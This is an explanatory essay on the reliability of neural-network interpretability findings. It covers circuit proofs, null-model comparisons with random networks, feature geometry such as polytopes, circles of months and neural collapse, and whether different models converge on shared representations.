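A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee this way. If the explanation describes the network badly, the ideal network will be far from the real one, and the program will guarantee little or nothing. A network with random weights gets about one answer in 120 right, so no explanation could yield a guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy for it.

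For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either. The program would save more time on larger groups, because its work grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran that search several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee, which is harmless because every guarantee is valid.

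The other 55 networks also answered almost every pair correctly, so the failure was in the explanation or the proof. Wu and colleagues examined the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not follow their explanation. In some, the direction a varied from unit to unit, and in others some pairs of points were missing. The average guarantee for these 45 networks was about zero. The remaining ten or so of the 55 seemed to follow the explanation, but their guarantees still fell short of 95 per cent.

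The explanation did worse on the group that gives the icosahedron, where it did not fit 78 per cent of networks. Publishing only the best-looking icosahedron would have been very misleading.

A weak guarantee is also poor evidence that an explanation is false, and is much less informative than a strong one. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and may do it badly. The researchers who translated the coset explanation also proposed a rival one, though they acknowledged that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

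### Explanations of random networks

Nobody can list every input to a language model, so researchers usually rely on weaker evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that most popular methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These methods include maps of which parts of an image matter, classifiers that read properties from activations, and searches for circuits.

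The paper separates four kinds of failure. First, a result may be unstable, changing with the sample or the random start, or it may come from searching many possibilities without correcting for chance. Second, every explanation of the permitted type may fit badly. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Fourth, researchers may measure something other than what they claim. For example, they may conclude that a network computes a property because they can read that property from its activations.

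To catch some of these failures, the paper runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B random networks. If k of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). If none of 20 random networks does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers can also use milder null models, for example by shuffling the labels or randomly rotating one layer's activations.

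Trained networks did better than 100 random networks in some comparisons but not others. Classifiers could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones at every layer of a trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. A third test used the activations of a small Pythia language model to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The word vectors already contained much of this information before the network had done any computation. By the final layers, though, the trained network was clearly better than networks with the same word vectors and random weights elsewhere.

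Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for finding the features that circuits use. They are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it, often with the help of a language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a good automated interpretability score is not evidence that a feature came from training. As with the film-review classifiers, the likely reason is that a network with random weights still preserves differences between words.

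### Many circuits for one behaviour

Comparing a network with random ones doesn't help us choose between explanations that all depend on training. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

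Besides finding many perfect circuits, the paper worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. It tested only two candidate algorithms and found that the same network implemented both, each in several places, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent in every case.

Choosing the smallest circuit does not always settle which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit reproduces the behaviour when the other is removed, so the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B are equally small and accurate. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the circuit containing only B. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit containing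 only A, so the right explanation includes both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the candidates.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map between the algorithm's quantities and the network's activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which means looking for each quantity along certain directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that the two give the same outputs and that different inputs always produce different activations.

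The second assumption explains why the result is possible. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute whatever value the algorithm would have at that point, even if the network never computes that value.

Experiments showed the problem in cases the theorem does not cover. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is Anna, and matched it to language models with random weights. The match reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, although such models cannot do the task. The map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so its complexity may be informative, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

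The theorem resembles Hanson's result that enough circles can approximate any closed path. In both cases, a good fit is no evidence because the method has no limits. However, Hanson's circles get as close as one likes to the path, whereas the match between network and algorithm is exact. More importantly, a fully known path has only one Fourier series, so two astronomers with perfect data would arrive at the same circles, but two researchers with perfect access to a network could match it to entirely different algorithms. The remedy in both cases is to limit the method. Ptolemy's model became testable because it used a fixed number of circles, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise with linear maps. This requires assuming that networks encode information linearly, and there is good evidence that they do not always do so.

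### The case for useful explanations

Circuit research on language models has had successes. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name. They also found backup parts that took over when they removed the main ones. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activations that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced these with activations for California, the kind of swap described above, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin, which was the specific wrong answer the circuit predicted. They also reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

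Some researchers conclude that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, so long as it helps people predict or control a network. If two circuits both let an engineer fix a fault, it may not matter which one correctly describes the network. For example, the company Goodfire has described using features from sparse autoencoders to detect personal information for the retailer Rakuten, and engineers can judge a detector like that by how often it is right.

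*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this view, but adds that a test of usefulness also needs a null model, since a method may appear useful even when a random network would have served as well. It also notes that circuits often fail to predict behaviour on new kinds of input. Related studies in 2026 found that when models reason in hidden activations instead of words, the supposed thoughts often have no effect on the answer.

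The argument from usefulness is convincing when people can check the results directly. It is weaker when they want to use an explanation to predict how a model will behave in situations they can't test, which is a common reason for studying circuits. Explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input may give different ones on the next, just as different sets of epicycles can fit half an orbit and then diverge.

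### Circuits on the six tests

The main weakness of circuit claims is that researchers can choose which units to include, how to remove the others and what kind of map to allow, and rival choices often fit perfectly. Wu and colleagues also had some freedom, because they fitted their points and directions separately to each network, but the proof prevents that freedom from creating false support.

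The null-model test has exposed real problems with classifiers and sparse autoencoders. A circuit claim that has not faced it deserves little confidence.

The explanation based on points did well on prediction, accounting for how often networks learn each representation. The matrix explanation had led Chughtai and colleagues to expect, wrongly, that networks would have no preference between the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices.

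Interventions are the usual evidence for circuits, but the permutation networks show that this evidence can be weak when nobody asks what a rival explanation would predict. The swap from Texas to California is better evidence, because few other explanations of the model would predict the answer Sacramento.

A circuit is a proposed mechanism, so the fifth test is whether we can explain why training should produce it. There is a partial explanation for permutations. In 2024 Depen Morwani and colleagues studied similar networks whose units square their inputs, and proved that the solution separating right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin must have the single-representation structure that Chughtai and colleagues observed. No comparable explanation exists for the circuits found in large language models.

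Even the best explanation often fails in new domains. It fits 55 per cent of networks trained on the permutations of five things (S₅), 52 per cent of those trained on the permutations of four, and 22 per cent of those trained on the even permutations of five. All these networks have a single hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

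## The geometry of features: polytopes, simplexes and circles

A claim about a circuit depends on knowing what the network's activations represent. Most researchers assume that a network encodes each feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. These directions sometimes form regular shapes, including tetrahedra in toy networks and a circle of the twelve months in large language models. Mathematicians can derive some of these shapes, which nobody could do for Kepler's nested solids. But even when a shape is real and its origin is well understood, the network may not use it for anything.

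### Five features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two units, and the feature "French" has the direction (1, 0) while the feature "about law" has the direction (0, 1). A French legal text then gives the activations (1, 1). To read off a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Directions at right angles have a dot product of zero, so neither feature affects the reading of the other. But a layer with 4,096 units can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably encodes far more features than that.

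Superposition gets around this limit by letting the directions overlap. For example, five features can share a plane if their directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the others. Slightly longer directions can restore the lost 0.31.

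The network can fail when two features are on together. Neighbouring corners cause no problem, but if the first and third features are both on, each gives a reading of only 0.19, while the second, which is off, gives 0.62. After the subtraction, the network's output shows the second feature as on and the other two as off. Superposition therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually off.

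Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the error when two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the network errs only when both are active, and its average squared error is 2p². If the network instead gives the whole dimension to one feature and ignores the other, the error is p. With p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. For larger layers, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved that if n directions are spread as evenly as possible in d dimensions, a ReLU can identify any combination of up to on the order of √d active features. For 4,096 units, that is about 64 features.

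### Pairs, tetrahedra and square antiprisms

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is the amount, usually negative, added to each reading. In the main experiment, 400 features shared 30 dimensions. The features were artificial, and all were equally important, equally sparse and independent of one another.

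To see how the features shared the space, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each one had to itself. If every feature's direction has length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products of that feature's direction with every direction, including itself. In the pentagon it is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. As they made the features sparser, the fractions clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a particular shape, instead of falling smoothly.

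| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These are all polytopes, the general name for polygons, solids and their equivalents in higher dimensions. A layer with 30 dimensions holds many small ones at right angles to each other, so features in different polytopes do not interfere.

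Most of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere would settle as they repel one another. It is named after J. J. Thomson, who also worked on vortex atoms. In the toy network, overlap between directions acts like repulsion because it raises the loss. A square antiprism is a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees, which moves that face's corners further from those of the opposite face. Someone guided by taste might have predicted the cube instead. Later, *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the features' fractions add up to the full number of dimensions, the features must fall into separate balanced groups of this kind. The proof assumes this condition, and the trained toy networks meet it.

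Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true", and thought there was a good chance it was partly specific to their toy model. Their own experiments gave reasons for caution. When they made one of five features in a pentagon sparser than the others, the pentagon bent, then suddenly collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, and the network stopped representing the fifth. Features that tended to occur together moved side by side or merged into their average. The shapes also depend on the loss. In a similar model described by Shi and colleagues, a different loss favours one large block of overlapping features instead of small polytopes.

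### Features from real text

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the same kind of network but replaced the artificial features with words. They used the 10,000 most common words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". Each of the 1.6 million training samples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word's feature was 1 if the word appeared there and 0 otherwise.

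Overlap between words' directions can help the network because real words are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. When "Christmas" is absent, the ReLU can remove the false signal. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test samples that contained it.

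Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. These shapes depended on how tightly the network had to compress the words. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions but faded with 800. Prieto and colleagues then added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the clusters returned at 800. The penalty brought them back because storing 10,000 words along directions of length 1 takes squared weights that add up to 10,000, whereas storing only the 200 strongest patterns of co-occurrence takes 200.

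A simpler experiment, with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran in a cycle, showed the change from one kind of shape to the other. The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension. The polytopes that Elhage and colleagues found are therefore one of several outcomes. Large language models are trained on correlated words, usually with weight decay, so clusters and circles seem more likely in them than neat polytopes.

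### Why the months form a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found circles of weekdays and months in the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on many layers but not all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles from how often words appear near each other. They give each pair of words a score that is zero if the two appear together as often as chance would predict, and higher if they do so more often. The argument for the months then goes as follows:

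1. Suppose the score depends only on the interval between two months. January and February then have the same score as December and January. In a 12 × 12 table of scores, each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry brought round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix.
2. A word embedding model gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The simplest models in effect learn the strongest eigenvectors of the table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue.
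3. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves, or Fourier modes. Number the months j = 0 to 11 and take the list cos(30°·kj), which goes through k cycles a year. Multiplying it by the table adds up contributions from months d places later and d places earlier. These have the same score, C(d), and cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) = 2·cos A·cos B. The result is the same wave multiplied by λₖ = Σ C(d)·cos(30°·kd), where the sum covers all twelve months. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue.
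4. Suppose the scores are 64 for a month with itself and 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 for months one to six apart, in arbitrary units. The eigenvalues for one to six cycles a year are then 127, 63, 39, 27, 23 and 21. There is also a constant mode, but it is the same for every month and disappears when we subtract the average.
5. The strongest pair is therefore the cosine and sine with one cycle a year. Using them as horizontal and vertical positions puts January at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.50), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). The twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock.

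The next pair of waves completes two cycles a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape in a three-dimensional plot. Halving the score with each month was arbitrary. Other scores that fall smoothly as months get further apart usually make the slowest wave the strongest too, so a circle requires little more than nearby months tending to appear in similar passages.

Karkada and colleagues found that the theory's predictions closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. Historical years, which do not repeat, form an open, rippled curve, as the theory also predicts.

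Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from a table covering 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out May because "may" is also a verb.) The derivation above uses only those co-occurrences, so it can't explain why the circle remained. It remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The months' own block makes up only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so deleting it barely affects the strongest waves. Karkada and colleagues could recover the order of the months from a handful of highly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

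### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory from cycles to any group of symmetries. They first repeated the result for the months on another collection of text. The match between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and fell to 0.35 when they shuffled the months' names.

The next case was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Which chords occur close together depends mostly on the interval between them, so moving every chord up or down by the same amount changes little. The same is true of swapping major and minor in a mirror-like way. With these symmetries, 19 numbers can replace a table of 300 and account for 82 per cent of its variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory then implies that the chords lie on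 two interleaved circles in the order of the circle of fifths, where C is next to G rather than C sharp. The embeddings matched this at 0.98, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because the shape follows algebraically from the symmetry. The same arrangement appeared in a small transformer trained on chords, which is better evidence, though the prediction there used the network's own activations.

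The third case was a sphere. Other researchers had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations much as they lie in the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that the activations would also contain finer patterns, called spherical harmonics, and found them in the expected order in five of the seven models.

They had more trouble showing that the pattern comes from text. Of 24 astronomy books, they kept the four whose word statistics correlated with the stars' true positions. These four gave a rough sphere with a match of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. Since they chose the books for that correlation, the sphere is weak evidence about astronomical writing in general. A collection of Wikipedia text 130 times as large showed almost no correlation.

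### Waves in maps of human genes

Geneticists had encountered similar mathematics decades earlier. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped human gene frequencies using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Their maps showed gradients and waves across whole continents, which the researchers interpreted as traces of ancient migrations, such as the spread of farming into Europe.

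In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that principal component analysis produces such waves whenever genetic similarity falls steadily with distance, even in simulated populations that had no such migrations. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) introduced a version that corrects for this effect.

The migrations may still have happened, but the waves were poor evidence for them, because people who live near each other tend to be related even without a migration. Researchers usually find circles of months with the same method. A circle shows that neighbouring months have similar activations, but not that the network moves around the circle to work out dates.

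### Whether the network uses the shape

Three claims about the circle of months are easy to confuse: that it exists, that the statistics of text produce it, and that the network computes with it. There is good evidence that the circle exists. It is well established that the statistics of text produce it in word embeddings, and plausible that they do so in large language models. To find out whether a network computes with the circle, researchers have to intervene in the network.

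*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" with ordinary addition. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than going halfway around the circle as one might guess.

When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from month questions into sums, the model gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases and never named a month. Month questions with totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both totals correspond to September. A network that moved around a twelve-month circle would have ended at the same point for both, so this result counts against that explanation.

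The model does use circles for the addition, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers rather than months. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the signal tenfold to change the model's answers through these circles, so other parts of the network probably also contribute.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between the days on the weekday circle have meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that early hours shift a day's activations towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding the words "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Pushing the activations part of the way towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted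 for a train, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by an hour or two.

When researchers moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, the output stayed almost the same near each day and changed quickly in between. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters with nothing between them. So although the weekdays lie on a circle, the researchers drew the curve joining them, and the model seems to represent the days as seven separate states.

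Some networks compute with such shapes. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether one American city lies north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of another, and it encoded the cities' coordinates along a few directions. Its accuracy was 98 per cent, and still 93 per cent when they kept only those directions. Removing only those directions reduced it to 22 per cent, about as good as guessing. No pair of cities appeared more than once in the data, so the network learned this map from the task, not from how often cities appeared together.

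### Neural collapse

Researchers observed the regular shape of neural collapse before theorists derived it. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They kept training image classifiers after the classifiers labelled every training image correctly. The last layer's activations for images of the same class converged almost to the class average. The class averages became equally distant from their common centre and from one another. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from that centre, approached −1/(C − 1).

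This shape is a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. For ten classes, the directions from the center to any two class averages are about 96 degrees apart. The final layer's weights lined up with these directions, so the network in effect assigned each image to the nearest class average.

A simplex separates the classes as widely as possible. Suppose there are C arrows of length 1, and the cosine between every pair is c. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot be lower than −1/(C − 1), the value for a simplex.

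Theorists often use an "unconstrained features" model to explain why training finds this arrangement. They assume that the earlier layers can produce any activations in the last layer, and show that the simplex then gives the lowest loss. The standard result also assumes that every class has the same number of examples and that the layer has at least C − 1 dimensions. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a more general hypothesis, which replaces equal angles with an even spread over a sphere. Real networks only approach the ideal shape, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that they start approaching it before they fit all their training data.

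Language models are far from these conditions. They choose among tens of thousands of tokens with very unequal frequencies, typically have only a few thousand dimensions, and cannot predict every token correctly.

The derivation also doesn't depend on what the images show. The simplex comes from the task and the loss, so it doesn't reflect how the classes are related. Cats are as far from dogs as from lorries, and the same derivation would apply to a network that had memorised random labels. If a classifier had the twelve months as its classes and met all the conditions, the months would all be equally far apart and would not form a circle.

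### Applying the six tests

The polytope account holds up well within the toy model. Nobody adjusted the fractions to fit, and a version of the network without the ReLU shows no superposition. For two features in one dimension, calculations correctly predicted when trained networks would begin to share it between them. Changing the sparsity changes the shapes, and the repulsion between overlapping features provides a mechanism for them. But the account fails in new domains. When Prieto and colleagues gave the same kind of network real words, it produced clusters and circles.

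The statistical explanation of the circle has little freedom to fit the data, since one number sets how fast the scores fall with the interval. It does better than shuffled labels, and its predictions about years and stars succeeded. The evidence from intervention is weaker, because the circle remained after the months' co-occurrences were deleted, and the explanation had to be broadened to include other seasonal words. A tougher test would be whether the circle disappears when a language model is trained on text with the seasons scrambled. The mechanism has also been proved only for word embeddings. The theory has carried over to chords and stars, but Storan and colleagues chose these for their clear symmetry, and acknowledge that many groups of words lack it.

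The claim that Llama-3.1-8B computes dates by moving around the circle of months fails two of the tests. Simple word embeddings, which do no arithmetic with dates, serve as a null model, and they have the circle too. Feucht and colleagues then intervened on the model and showed that it adds decimal numbers instead.

Neural collapse has no adjustable parameters, since the number of classes fixes the angle. It also has a mechanism, if one accepts that the last layer's activations can move freely. Its main weakness is its narrow domain, though researchers can predict from its conditions where it should occur.

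## Do different networks converge on one representation?

Separately trained language models arrange the months in a circle. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks in general come to represent the world in the same way, even when one learns from photographs and another from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. On this hypothesis, training data are like the shadows, and networks should approach the same statistical model of the reality behind the data as they grow larger and learn more tasks.

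### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to converge on one representation. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it. Training also favours simple solutions, which should keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated representations of their own.

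They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. This world consists of separate events, each with exactly one photograph and one caption. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. If it learns perfectly, the dot product of the vectors for observations a and b equals, apart from a constant,

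log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) )

P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. Suppose rain appears 10 per cent of the time and umbrellas 5 per cent. If they were independent, they would appear together 0.5 per cent of the time. If they actually appear together 2 per cent of the time, the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a)P(b) is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. The ratio is the same for photographs as for captions, so both networks should learn the same dot products.

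Huh and colleagues tested this idea on colours. They compared two measures of how similar colours are, one learned by language models from text and the other based on which colours appear near each other in photographs. Both measures gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as human perception.

### How alike the networks were

For the main comparison, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. For each picture, they found the 10 others with the closest vectors, then did the same for its caption. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of these neighbours that match. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their 10 neighbours, that pair scores 0.2.

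Better language models tended to have representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another. But the highest similarity score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

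Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the items with one another instead of only the closest ones. For each network, it subtracts the average vector from every item's vector, then tabulates the dot product of every pair, which makes 523,776 pairs for 1,024 items. CKA measures how well the two networks' tables match, from 0 to 1, and ignores differences in overall scale.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same kind. They switched to a nearest-neighbour measure because it may not matter exactly how different two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This reason is sensible, but they chose the new measure after seeing that CKA gave little support for convergence.

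### High scores without any agreement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that interpreting a similarity score requires knowing what unrelated representations would score. For CKA, that baseline depends on width, the number of units in a layer. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each item resembles itself and almost nothing else. Two unrelated networks can therefore produce similar tables of similarities between items, with large numbers where an item is compared with itself and numbers near zero elsewhere.

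If two networks' activations were pure noise, with n items and d dimensions each, their expected CKA would be roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this is 0.11 for 128 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations are less evenly spread than noise, so their chance scores are lower, but those scores also tend to rise with width.

The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem. If two lists of 10 neighbours are unrelated, each item on one list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other. The expected score is therefore about 0.01 at any width, and a score of 0.16 is about 16 times that.

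Depth causes a different error. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Suppose chance scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. If the pairs were independent, the best of 144 would average about 0.15, and the best of 2,304 about 0.17. Layers in the same network resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller, but deeper networks still have more chances to score well by luck. They are usually wider too, so both errors raise their scores.

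Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by shuffling:

1. Match each picture with its own caption and find the best score over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures. Use the same shuffle for every layer, and find the best score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle hundreds of times, and find the threshold t that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
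4. Replace the original score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with zero if s is below t.

If the original score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models. Unbiased CKA is a version of CKA that already removes most of the error due to width.

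| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and nearest neighbours, so the models have something in common overall. But for CKA, the rise in similarity with ability largely disappeared, and that rise is the main evidence that networks are converging.

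Gröger and colleagues also used a form of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close items. For most pairs of models, agreement on this measure was no higher than chance. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student.

### Neighbours in a larger crowd

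Even agreement on neighbours depends on how many items are searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items among as many as 15 million. The agreement score between vision and language models for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more pictures available, a vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

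When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest 10 items, the score between vision and language models stayed about the same as the set of items grew. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

### Structure without distances

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues therefore designed a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined all 1,024 items with 1,023 links, keeping the total length as short as possible, and then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap generally rose with model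 size, even after the shuffling correction.

Next, You and colleagues gave less credit to a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, a disagreement of 1 per cent removed almost two-thirds of the credit, and the local and global scores both fell to about 6 per cent of their original values. Any such requirement lowers the scores, and this setting is very strict. The more informative result is that the scores' rise with model size also weakened as they made the requirement stricter.

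### Ordering the hypotheses by strength

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues try to explain why these studies disagree. If two networks have the same distances between all items, they must also rank those distances in the same order. If the order is the same, they must have the same nearest neighbours and the same shortest set of links connecting all the items. The reverse does not hold. Squaring every distance, for example, changes the distances but keeps their order. The idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies the strongest of these claims, that networks agree on all distances, but the evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing nearest neighbours, and agreement on those is one of the weakest claims.

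This ordering also clarifies the result of You and colleagues. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models are of this kind, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but not clearly more often in larger models.

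Shi and colleagues also found a weakness in the shuffling correction. Its threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a corrected score of 0.375. A larger model with a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40 gets 0.25, so the correction reverses their order.

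Similarly, in LLaMA-1, a family of language models from Meta, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after correction. The evidence from LLaMA-1 is thin because Shi and colleagues tested only three sizes. Contrary to their prediction, the trend in these models also reversed when they corrected each pair of layers before picking the best. When they instead fixed the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested, so they consider global convergence an open question.

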